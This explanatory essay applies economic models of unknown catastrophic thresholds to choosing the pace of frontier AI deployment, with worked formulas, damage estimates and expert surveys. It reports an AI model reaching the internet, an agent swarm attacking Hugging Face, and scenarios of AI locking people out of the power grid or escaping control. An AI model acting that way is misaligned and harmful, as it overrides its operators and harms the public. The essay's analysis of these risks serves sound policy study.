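# Choosing how fast to deploy AI when catastrophic harm has a threshold

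## The decision, and what a threshold changes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and the governments that regulate them, have to choose how fast to make them more capable and how widely to deploy them. A faster pace brings benefits sooner, such as new medical treatments, scientific results and higher incomes. It may also bring a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on a scale that was impossible with earlier models, or the loss of human control over AI systems. If harm built up gradually, the decision would be fairly routine, because they could expand until the next bit of expansion did as much harm as good. But harm may stay small until expansion reaches some unknown level, and then become very large.

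Environmental economists have studied decisions like this for half a century. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) traces this work to a 1976 model by Cropper, in which pollution beyond an unknown level reduces welfare to zero. The later models it reviews concern fisheries, forests, aquifers and the climate. None of these models concerns AI. Reading "pollution" as "AI capability" is an analogy, and it holds only to the extent that AI harm has a threshold.

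Developers faced this choice in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays" from that summer's security work. In September, Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that forgoing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, "while building it too fast is reckless". OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again that month, after one of them got onto the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced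 it to, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### The terms

The level, x, is how far capability or deployment has advanced, and the pace is how quickly x rises. Anthropic's six-week delay slows the pace but doesn't determine what level the company will eventually reach.

Levels have no agreed unit. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested log-perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per piece, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. The worked examples that follow avoid this problem by using a scale for x that runs from 0 (no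 frontier AI) to 1 (everything developers could deploy).

A damage function gives the expected loss at each level of an activity, such as AI use. If doubling chatbot use always doubles the money lost to automated fraud, the damage function is a straight line. A threshold is a level beyond which a catastrophe happens or becomes much more likely. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, a blog post for environmental managers, gives the example of Chobe National Park in Botswana, where woodland turns to grassland once there are too many elephants.

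Irreversibility means that returning to the old level does not restore the old conditions, or restores them only slowly and at great expense. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall stolen copies.

Discounting gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as 74 today. This is one reason delay is a loss, but some of the loss has nothing to do with discounting. Amodei, for example, recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

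Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a 1% chance of losing 500 counts as a loss of 5. Expected utility takes the same weighted average of how much each outcome matters to the person choosing, so it can account for risk aversion. Someone who would accept a certain loss of 8 to avoid that gamble is risk-averse.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time or per unit of progress, given that none has happened yet. A reactor with a constant hazard rate of 2% a year faces the same 2% in its eleventh year, even if the first ten passed without an accident. For AI, the choice of unit matters because step risk comes with each advance to a new level, however long the advance takes, while state risk builds up with every month spent at a level.

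Hazards add up along the way, and the sum needs converting before anyone can read it as a probability. Cut a period of length T into many short intervals Δt. With a hazard rate λ, the catastrophe happens in any one interval with probability of about λΔt, so the chance of getting through that interval is 1 − λΔt. Multiply these chances together, let the intervals shrink, and the chance of getting through the whole period becomes exp(−λT). Where the hazard rate changes along the way, the cumulative hazard H, the running total of the hazard over the whole path, takes the place of λT. The probability of catastrophe is then

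P = 1 − exp(−H)

Ten years at 2% a year give H = 0.2 and a probability of 18%, slightly less than the 20% you get by adding the yearly risks. Fifty years give H = 1 and a probability of 63%. The probability is close to H when H is small, but as H keeps growing, the probability levels off toward 1 without reaching it.

A hazard of total collapse also works like extra discounting. If a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year would wipe out every later benefit, the present value of the 100 due in ten years falls from 74 to 61, because the benefit might never arrive. Polasky and colleagues credit William Reed with the method behind this result and compare the effect to the way a higher risk of death makes a person more impatient. They also separate hazards that managers cannot influence from hazards that depend on what managers do. People disagree about which kind AI resembles. Amodei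 (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for the second kind. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is wrong, slowing down could delay the benefits without making anyone safer.

### Three damage curves

Suppose each unit of x brings one unit of benefit, so the maximum, x = 1, is worth 1. What level of x is best?

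The first case is smooth damage, equal to c·x²/2, where c sets how quickly harm builds up. The net value is x − c·x²/2. A small further step adds benefit at a rate of 1 and harm at a rate of c·x, so expansion raises net value until the two rates are equal, at x = 1/c. With c = 2, the best level is 0.5. Small errors around that level reduce net value only slightly. A developer who overshoots to 0.6 gets a net value of 0.24 instead of 0.25.

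Now suppose the threshold is known to be 0.5, with no damage up to and including that level and a loss D beyond it. The net value rises steadily up to 0.5 and then drops by D. If D is larger than 0.5, the best policy is to go to exactly 0.5. With a smaller loss, it would be better to accept the catastrophe and continue to 1. There is no reason to leave a margin below the threshold, since every level up to 0.5 is equally safe. As long as D is larger than 0.5, its size doesn't affect the decision, so a loss of 1 and a loss of 1,000 lead to the same policy.

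Nobody has a map like that for AI. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Pachocki put the model behind the first ChatGPT at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. It was not obvious beforehand that they would appear there. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but admits that he does not know what they will be. New abilities are not catastrophes, but developers are in the same position with both, because they can measure a model's current level but cannot tell what will happen at the next one.

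So let the location of the threshold be uncertain, and write F(x) for the probability that it lies below x. Whoever goes to level x collects the benefit x and loses D with probability F(x). The expected net value is

V(x) = x − D·F(x)

The formula counts the full benefit even if catastrophe follows. In Cropper's version the catastrophe wipes out everything, which would make the expected value x·(1 − F(x)). In both versions, value drops suddenly at any given threshold, but averaging over the possible thresholds makes the expected value change gradually.

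Pannell Discussions gives a numerical example of this. If the best guess for the threshold is 0.5 but is very uncertain, moving from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the probability of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, whereas if the threshold is known to be 0.5, the same move raises it from 0 to 100%. The 4-point increase can be reproduced with a triangular distribution, whose density rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to a peak at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at x = 1. Up to the midpoint, F(x) = 2x², so expected damage is 2D·x². This is the smooth damage of the first case with c = 4D, so the best level is 1/(4D), provided that D is at least about as large as the whole benefit.

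| Loss D | Best level, threshold known to be at 0.5 | Best level, threshold unknown | Chance of catastrophe at that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.1% |

The size of the loss matters again: doubling it halves the best level. Doubt about the threshold weakens the case for holding back near the best guess of where it lies, but creates a case for holding back at 0.2 or 0.3, where a known threshold at 0.5 gives none. The table, in which doubt lowers the best level, is therefore consistent with the post on Pannell Discussions, which concludes that doubt should make managers less drastic. The post covers one small step near the best guess.

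Risk aversion shifts the decision in the same direction as a larger D, because it puts more weight on the worst outcomes. The size of the shift is less clear. In a numerical example on Pannell Discussions, strong risk aversion raised the best intensity of preventive effort only from 0.75 to 0.8. A commenter, Thomas Brinsmead, replied that the effect was small because the stakes were modest, with the benefits of prevention about one and a half times its cost, and that a catastrophe ten or more times as costly would change the answer substantially. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe have stakes closer to Brinsmead's in mind.

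V(x) doesn't include time, so it ranks levels without showing how fast to move between them. Pace affects the decision through discounting, state risk, and what people do with the time that a slower pace gives them. Amodei bases his case on the last of these. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. In the notation here, the extra time would lower F(x) or D before developers take the next step.

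### Why this is still not ordinary smooth damage

With smooth damage of the form c·x²/2, each further step does more harm than the last. An unknown threshold instead gives an S-shaped curve. Expected damage rises more and more steeply up to the threshold's most likely location and then flattens, because someone who commits in advance to going that far has probably already triggered the catastrophe, so going further adds little expected damage. In the example, V(x) falls after its first peak and starts rising again near x = 1. For a loss of D = 1, the far end is worth 0 and the first peak 0.125, so stopping early is better. The two are equal when the loss is about 0.85. The usual advice to advance until the next step's harm equals its benefit is therefore unsafe here, because harm and benefit are also equal at the bottom of the dip.

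That flattening applies to a plan made at the start. A developer who gets far along and sees that nothing has gone wrong is in a different position, because survival is evidence about where the threshold is. At the start, the chance that the threshold lies between 0.75 and 0.76 is only 1%. A developer who has reached 0.75 and knows that it hasn't crossed the threshold can rule out every lower location, so the chance of crossing in the next 0.01 is nearly 8%, against 4% for a developer in the same position at 0.5. At least with this distribution, a good record makes the levels already reached look safer, but not the next one.

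Small damage so far is also a poor guide to damage ahead. Under smooth damage, a developer who sees a loss of 0.01 at x = 0.1 can infer that c is 2 and work out the harm at every other level. Losses below a threshold don't allow this inference. Brinsmead, writing about ecosystems on Pannell Discussions, argues that if crossing a threshold is catastrophic, managers can learn very little about the costs near it from the costs they observe before it. Amodei reasons in the same way about an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He expects that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and more ability could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast may well be wrong, but the small damage in July is not evidence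 against it.

Finally, nobody can undo crossing the threshold. If damage rises smoothly, a developer can find the best level by trial, going to 0.6, noticing that things have got slightly worse, and returning to 0.5. Brinsmead warns against running that experiment on an irreversible threshold and compares it to testing whether carbon monoxide would be fatal to him personally. The warning depends on how permanent the change is. Polasky and colleagues describe a lake model by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock in which the water can recover after it turns murky, and the best policy typically lets the lake collapse from time to time and then restores it.

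## What damage functions exist for AI harms

The examples so far used assumed damage functions, whereas climate economists estimate theirs, partly by judgment. DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, converts warming into a share of world output lost. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks down the 3.12% loss that the 2023 version assigns to 3°C of warming: 1.62% of GDP from a synthesis of published studies, 1% for tipping points, and 0.5% that the modelers added by judgment for damages the studies missed. DICE makes the loss proportional to the square of warming, so the figure for 3°C determines the loss at every other temperature, such as 0.35% at 1°C and 12.5% at 6°C.

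Tipping points make the climate damage curve higher but don't put a jump in it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recounts Martin Weitzman's 2012 argument that catastrophic thresholds call for a steeper function. How sharply the curve bends is one of the main influences on the best carbon tax. So climate economists haven't settled on the curve's shape either. But they agree on temperature as the measure of the level of climate change, and they have plenty of estimates of the harm. One meta-analysis fitted seven candidate curves to 69 of these estimates.

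Researchers can use the climate damage curve for AI's contribution to global warming. For other AI harms, the closest counterpart appears to be a set of cyber-risk models from December 2025, which rest largely on expert judgment. Most other work supplies only part of a damage function, either a loss without a probability or a probability without the level of AI at which it applies.

### Curves that theorists assume

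Theory papers assume a damage function because they can't calculate anything without one. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make the loss proportional to the new technology's productivity, so a disaster can grow only in proportion to what the technology produces. Charles Jones considers the loss of everything, which leaves no small accidents to learn from. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't cover how to estimate the damage, so a regulator using it would have to get that figure from somewhere else.

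*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, has the hazard rise exponentially with capability. Capability F runs from 0 to 1, and the hazard per unit of capability is a·exp(cF). To choose c, the paper assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the range. The share in the second half is

(e^c − e^(c/2)) / (e^c − 1) = e^(c/2) / (e^(c/2) + 1)

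Setting this equal to 0.75 gives e^(c/2) = 3, so c = 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. The hazard at the top of the range is then e^c = 9 times the hazard at the bottom.

The 0.75 doesn't come from observing AI, and the paper calls the scenario illustrative. The hazard would rise 2.25-fold over the range with 0.6, and 81-fold with 0.9. The exponential form also doesn't settle whether there is a threshold. It could describe a danger that grows with capability, or a single sharp threshold that nobody can locate but that is more likely to lie at high levels than at low ones. The probability of catastrophe on the way up is the same in both cases.

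### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that convert an AI's score on hacking tests into expected economic damage per year. The team, based mainly at the non-profit SaferAI, argues that developers test whether an AI has reached a capability threshold and then add safeguards, but because nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

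*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models that each cover one type of attack and start from a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. Expected yearly damage is the product of four numbers: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs the victim. Experts estimate how each number would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty in Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking problems. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of total damage.

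In seven of the nine types of attack, the best AI of 2025 already raised expected damage above the baseline. AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks would raise it much further. Expected damage is the product of four numbers: how many groups attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. All four contributed to the increase. Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, it becomes $101 million, about five times as much.

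This is a real damage function, but an unreliable one. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one model in a Delphi study (experts answer separately, discuss their differences and answer again). To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team prompted language models to act as experts, and one human checked their answers for implausible values. The human experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the cost varied much more than their estimates of success rates, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts expected less total damage than the humans did, and that gap also widened with difficulty. So the curve is least certain at the high end, where a developer deciding whether to go further needs it most. Benchmarks also have a maximum score, and the curve can't distinguish a model that reaches it from a more dangerous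 successor. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

An older piece of evidence, on biological misuse, covers much less of the chain from AI use to harm. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing hostile groups planned a biological attack. Having a language model made little difference to the plans, but models have improved so much since then that the result is probably out of date. A new exercise of this kind would still measure only how good the plans are. Calculating expected deaths would also require estimates of how many groups would try, how many could carry out their plan, and how far the disease would spread.

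### Prices for imagined disasters

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Twelve of these were specific enough to estimate their damage.

In one scenario, AI systems that manage the power grid start causing blackouts to balance it, and later lock people out. Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months. The EU and the US together use about 6,570 terawatt-hours a year, so 5% of three months' demand is 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 for each undelivered megawatt-hour, the loss is $0.82 trillion. With 15% unmet and a price of $15,000, the loss is $3.69 trillion. Their estimate is the midpoint, $2.26 trillion.

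The loss estimate depends heavily on the price per megawatt-hour, which comes from a study of the Texas grid and applies to outages of 8 to 16 hours. A hospital with a generator can get through 16 hours but perhaps not three months of shortages, so the true loss could be considerably higher. It could also be lower if factories and households found ways to adapt.

| Scenario in the Playbook | Basis of the price | Loss |
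| --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacks financial systems and steals money | "Billions of dollars" in the original story | $3 billion |
| Email assistant makes its users anxious | Medical costs of 2.74 million more US adults with anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion a year |
| Power shortages in the EU and US | Value of undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion |
| US–China conflict | Two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
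| Security AI paralyzes US infrastructure | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| Bioweapons cause worldwide chaos | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Shutdown of an automated economy | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Pandemic kills 25 to 35% of humanity | $50,000 per life | $120 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of world wealth and an older estimate based on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion |

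Extinction comes out only 4.5 times as costly as the worse of the two pandemics. This is mostly because Stix and colleagues use a low value for a life, taken from a 2004 book by Richard Posner. US regulators use values above $10 million, at least 200 times as much. At $10 million per life, the same pandemic would cost $24,000 trillion, about 50 times the world's wealth, so money is not a useful unit for harms this large.

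In the notation of the earlier examples, the Playbook gives values of D but no F(x). Stix and colleagues deliberately left out how likely each scenario is and what level of ability it would require.

### What insurers can add

Insurers normally get the missing probabilities from past claims, but there are hardly any for AI catastrophes. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) explains that actuaries already have the mathematics for disasters that hit many customers at once, but lack the loss history to calibrate it, so they have to use numbers from events such as cloud outages.

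More claims data would solve only part of the problem. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), insurers want to assess how likely and how severe losses are, and they want losses to be independent and limited in size. A catastrophe beyond an unknown threshold would probably meet none of these conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that larger ones, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, are practically uninsurable. AI insurance premiums may therefore become a good guide to moderate losses without ever reflecting the catastrophic losses that matter most in choosing how fast to deploy.

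Carpenter and colleagues propose having underwriters estimate losses from AI catastrophes before there are any claims to learn from. They base the idea on terrorism insurance, where a US government program asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One such attack was a car bomb in Atlanta loaded with 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, and the program specified the street corner and the wind speed. In the proposed process, called "dark speculation", one group would write equally detailed stories about AI catastrophes. Underwriters in a separate group would estimate how often each event would occur and what it would cost. The first group would add the result to a published total, then write another story.

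The mathematics is a Lévy process, which here means a running total made up of a steady trend, small random fluctuations and occasional large jumps:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + … + Z_N(t))

X falls when losses occur. The trend is αt, the fluctuations are σw(t), and N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, with losses Z₁, Z₂ and so on. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ a year and cause an average loss of ξ, the expected loss from them is λξ a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate identifies only a share π of the imagined risks and therefore underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ.

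Suppose the underwriters gave the Playbook's power shortage a 1% chance each year (a made-up figure). The expected loss would be $22.6 billion a year, and an analyst with π = 0.2 would miss about $18 billion of it.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is a sensible precaution, because underwriters can assign a very low frequency to a vivid story. But the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Underwriters of AI catastrophes would have nothing comparable to terrorism underwriters' experience of bombs and damaged buildings, and if they had all read the same few papers, they could easily all be wrong in the same direction. The model also requires the jumps to have a finite average and well-behaved higher moments, which excludes the heaviest tails. The procedure leaves out slowly growing harm by design.

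The more serious gap for choosing a pace is that λ is a rate per year that isn't tied to capability. One remedy would be to ask the underwriters to estimate λ at several capability levels, much as Murray and colleagues did with benchmark tasks. This would give a damage function, though one still based on guesses.

### What experts expect

The largest set of expert ratings comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts in late 2025. Experts judged "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk in 2025–2030, assuming business as usual, by dividing 100 points among five levels (wording published by MIT FutureTech). A financial loss is negligible under $10,000, minor up to $1 million, substantial up to $100 million, severe up to $10 billion and catastrophic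 from $100 billion. More than a million deaths also count as catastrophic.

The experts gave an average probability of catastrophic harm of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. Eighteen of the 24 risks were at least 10%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks were still above 10%.

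These probabilities should not be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, plausibly belongs in two of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The top level is also very broad. It includes human extinction, yet Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, falls only just below it.

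That breadth explains much of the difference from other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the years, this is a hazard rate of about 0.04% a year. A 21.5% chance within five years is about 4.8% a year, more than a hundred times as high. The forecasts don't necessarily conflict, since the first is about human extinction and the second is about losses that a very bad hurricane could cause.

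Both questions ask about a date. If developers slowed down, AI would be less capable in 2030, and the probability of catastrophe by then would presumably be lower. Each respondent must have assumed some pace of progress, but nobody can recover it from the answers, so the answers are hard to use for choosing a pace.

Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion also don't belong to any of the five levels. Private insurance starts to run out in the same range, and the Playbook has no scenario between $6.3 billion and $2.26 trillion. These gaps matter because a smooth damage curve that reaches trillions has to pass through these amounts, while a curve with a threshold could skip them. The gap in the Playbook reflects which disasters people chose to write about, so it isn't evidence of a jump.

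### One expected loss, three kinds of danger

Suppose someone filled all these gaps and found that the expected loss at level x was $40x² billion. Different kinds of danger could produce this same expected loss. The loss could be exactly $40x² billion every time. There could instead be a threshold, with no loss below it and a loss of $1,000 billion above it, and a probability of 0.04x² that the threshold lies below x. Or losses could have a fat tail, so that they are usually small and occasionally enormous. The table shows all three cases at x = 0.5, using a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.25 and a minimum loss of $8x² billion for the fat-tailed case.

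| Kind of danger | Expected loss | Median loss | Chance of a loss above 100 | Chance of a loss above 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth curve | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Step at an unknown level | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Fat tail | 10 | 3.5 | 0.75% | 0.02% |

The expected losses also match at every other level. At x = 0.6, for example, all three are 14.4. A risk-neutral developer who had to commit to a level in advance would therefore choose the same level in all three cases.

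Early losses reveal a smooth curve, as in the earlier example, but they are a poor guide to the step and the fat tail. With the step, there is a 99% chance of seeing no loss. With the fat tail, there is an 87% chance that the first loss is smaller than the average, so it will usually make the danger look milder than it is. Expected losses alone don't show which of the three is closest to AI, so the case for a threshold needs separate evidence.

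### Evidence for and against a threshold

There is little direct evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes routes to extinction and permanent loss of human control, but does not establish a universal capability threshold that separates useful assistance from existential danger. It suggests that the danger from misaligned systems may depend on how capability combines with autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards. Stix and colleagues report no consensus on which abilities an AI would need to escape control, or at what level. These findings don't rule out a threshold, but they suggest that if there is one, it won't be a single point on a capability scale. The same model might be below the threshold when answering questions in a chat window but above it when running a power grid.

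Steady improvement at individual steps can look like a sudden new ability when we measure only whether an AI completes a long task. Such apparent jumps are the most tempting evidence for a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attack. With an 80% chance per step, an AI would complete the whole attack 0.08% of the time. That rises to 3.4% with a 90% chance per step, 19% with 95%, and 72% with 99%.

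With retries, the chance of success still rises steeply, but the rise starts at a lower per-step success rate. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% when each step succeeds 70% of the time, 7.6% at 80% and 97% at 90%.

But this is a jump in ability, and in Murray and colleagues' models the probability of success is only one of the four numbers that determine harm. If the other three stay the same, expected damage rises in proportion to the success rate, then levels off as that rate approaches 100%. In practice they will probably change. Criminals may take months to adopt a new tool, and defenders may use the same AI to fix the weaknesses it exploits. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for instance, ability didn't lead to much harm.

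A small change in ability can also produce a huge change in harm, just as a small change in how easily a disease spreads can produce a far larger outbreak. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to ten in total, counting the first. At 0.99, it leads to 100. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or some other limit stops it. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer while defenders delete the copies. This is an extrapolation from epidemiology, not a finding about any existing AI, but it's a better argument for a threshold in harm than sudden success on a test because it includes a reason why the damage would stop being contained.

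Some kinds of AI harm seem likely to rise steeply, because attacks have many steps and the factors multiply. A true threshold is plausible where harm can spread by itself, but none of this work has demonstrated or located one. Stix and colleagues write that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which people can't tell when they lost control and the damage has yet to appear. In that case, developers could already have crossed a threshold without any sign of it in recorded losses.

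## How far to go when a crossing is noticed at once

The earliest models of an unknown threshold assume that crossing it sets off the catastrophe immediately and that everyone notices. This strong assumption makes the problem simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution is a level at which to stop.

The first of these models, published by Kemp in 1976, is about eating a cake of unknown size, as a society might live off a mineral deposit without knowing how much is left. Rob's *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (1991) studied firms that enter a new market in turn without knowing how large it is. In the 1990s, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied the idea to environmental catastrophes. One of their examples is a coastal aquifer that seawater invades if people pump out more than some unknown amount of fresh water.

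Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, call this "ignorance uncertainty". The threshold has a fixed location and the only uncertainty is where it is, so all the risk is step risk. A society that stands still, or returns to a level it has already tried, faces no danger. They contrast this with events that also depend on chance, such as a disease that pollution makes possible but the weather sets off. Models of those events have state risk. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, objects that in most such models the catastrophe eventually happens even if people stop polluting. He finds it more realistic that people can avoid it by staying at a level that has proved safe.

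### What survival proves

A society that has safely reached level s can cut off the part of its prior (the beliefs it started with) that lies below s, and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. With F(x) as the prior probability that the threshold lies below x, the chance of crossing it on the way from s to x becomes

[F(x) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x. At the start, the chance that it lies between 0.5 and 0.6 is 10%, but this rises to 20% once a society has reached 0.5 safely. The hazard rate per unit of progress, h(x), is the density of the prior at x divided by 1 − F(x). For this prior, it equals 1/(1 − x), which is 1 at the start, 2 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.9.

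Diekert calls this kind of learning "affirmative", because the society finds out only that its present level is safe. It learns nothing about whether the threshold is more likely to be at 0.6 or at 0.9. He compares this to blowing up a balloon. People have seen enough balloons burst to have a good idea of which size is safe, but they can't tell when the one in their hands will burst. Developers of frontier AI have no earlier cases to learn from, so their prior is much closer to a guess.

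*The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* (1978) also updates beliefs from cumulative use alone, and calls the absence of exploration a regrettable omission. A mining company can drill test holes before it relies on a deposit. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably testing a system before release, which the classical model also leaves out.

### The stopping rule

Let B(x) be the yearly benefit at level x and r the discount rate. A benefit that continues forever is worth B(x)/r today, so 3 a year at a discount rate of 3% is worth 100. Crossing the threshold ends the benefit and causes damage D.

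Now take a society that knows x is safe and is considering a small advance, dx. The advance would add B′(x)dx to the yearly benefit, which is worth B′(x)dx/r. It would also trigger the catastrophe with probability h(x)dx, and the society would then lose the B(x)/r it already has and suffer the damage D. Going on pays as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss. The stopping level is where the two are equal:

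B′(x)/r = h(x)·[B(x)/r + D]

Liski and Salanié (2026) give a more general version of this condition in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. The right-hand side usually rises as the society advances, because the society has more to lose and because the next step is at least as dangerous as the last. The second reason depends on the prior. Diekert, like Liski and Salanié, assumes a prior whose hazard rate never falls.

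In the simplest example, B(x) = x and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Write d for rD, which converts the damage into a yearly amount. The rule becomes

1 = (x + d)/(1 − x), so x = (1 − d)/2

The stopping level is 0.5 when d = 0 and 0.25 when d = 0.5. If d is 1 or more, the society shouldn't start.

With this prior, the chance of catastrophe on the way to the stopping level equals that level. So with d = 0, the best policy has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. This result looks reckless, and it comes from two assumptions.

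The first is that with d = 0, people lose only what AI gave them. If the catastrophe would also destroy everything they had before, d has to include that loss. If AI could at most double the world's income, existing income equals the greatest possible benefit, so d = 1 and the best policy is not to start. If AI could multiply income by ten, existing income is only a ninth of the possible benefit, and the stopping level is 0.44. These calculations count every dollar equally, but extra income usually matters less to people who are already rich, which is a reason to stop earlier.

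The second assumption is that there is certainly a threshold between 0 and 1. If there is instead one with probability p, and every location is still equally likely, the stopping level is (1/p − d)/2, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

| Damage d | Threshold certain | 50% chance of a threshold | 10% chance of a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
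| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Starting is worthwhile only if p times d is less than 1. People can reasonably disagree about p because nobody has demonstrated a threshold for AI harm. If d = 1, someone who is certain that a threshold exists shouldn't start, while someone who thinks it 10% likely should deploy everything.

A higher discount rate can lead a society to stop earlier when the damage is a one-off loss, because the loss comes immediately while the benefits are spread over the future. Suppose the loss equals ten years of the full benefit. At a discount rate of 3%, d is 0.3 and the stopping level is 0.35. At 5%, d is 0.5 and the stopping level is 0.25. If the damage is instead a fixed loss every year forever, the discount rate cancels out and does not affect the stopping level.

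### Why the whole advance happens at once

Suppose a society with d = 0 plans to go to 0.5 and reconsiders when it reaches 0.3. It now knows that the threshold isn't below 0.3, but its plan already allowed for this, since it could only continue past 0.3 if it had survived that far. The target therefore stays at 0.5. Tsur and Zemel make the same point about resource owners, who learn as they go but have no reason to change their plan unless the catastrophe interrupts it.

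Going in stages doesn't reduce the risk either. Five steps of 0.1 have survival chances of 9/10, 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, which multiply to 50%, the same as for a single step to 0.5. The society learns nothing by waiting between steps, so if the next step is worth taking next year, it is worth taking now. Diekert proves that the best policy for a single decision-maker whose losses don't depend on how far past the threshold they go is to advance once, immediately, or not at all.

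At a discount rate of 3%, spreading the advance to 0.5 evenly over ten years would reduce its expected value by about 9% and leave the chance of catastrophe at 50%. So the classical model limits how far to go but gives no reason to go slowly.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to slow down AI because of an unknown threshold. But it follows from assumptions, some of which probably don't hold for AI. For example, Amodei's case for a slower pace relies on safety research making progress in the meantime, while the model assumes that nothing happens during that time.

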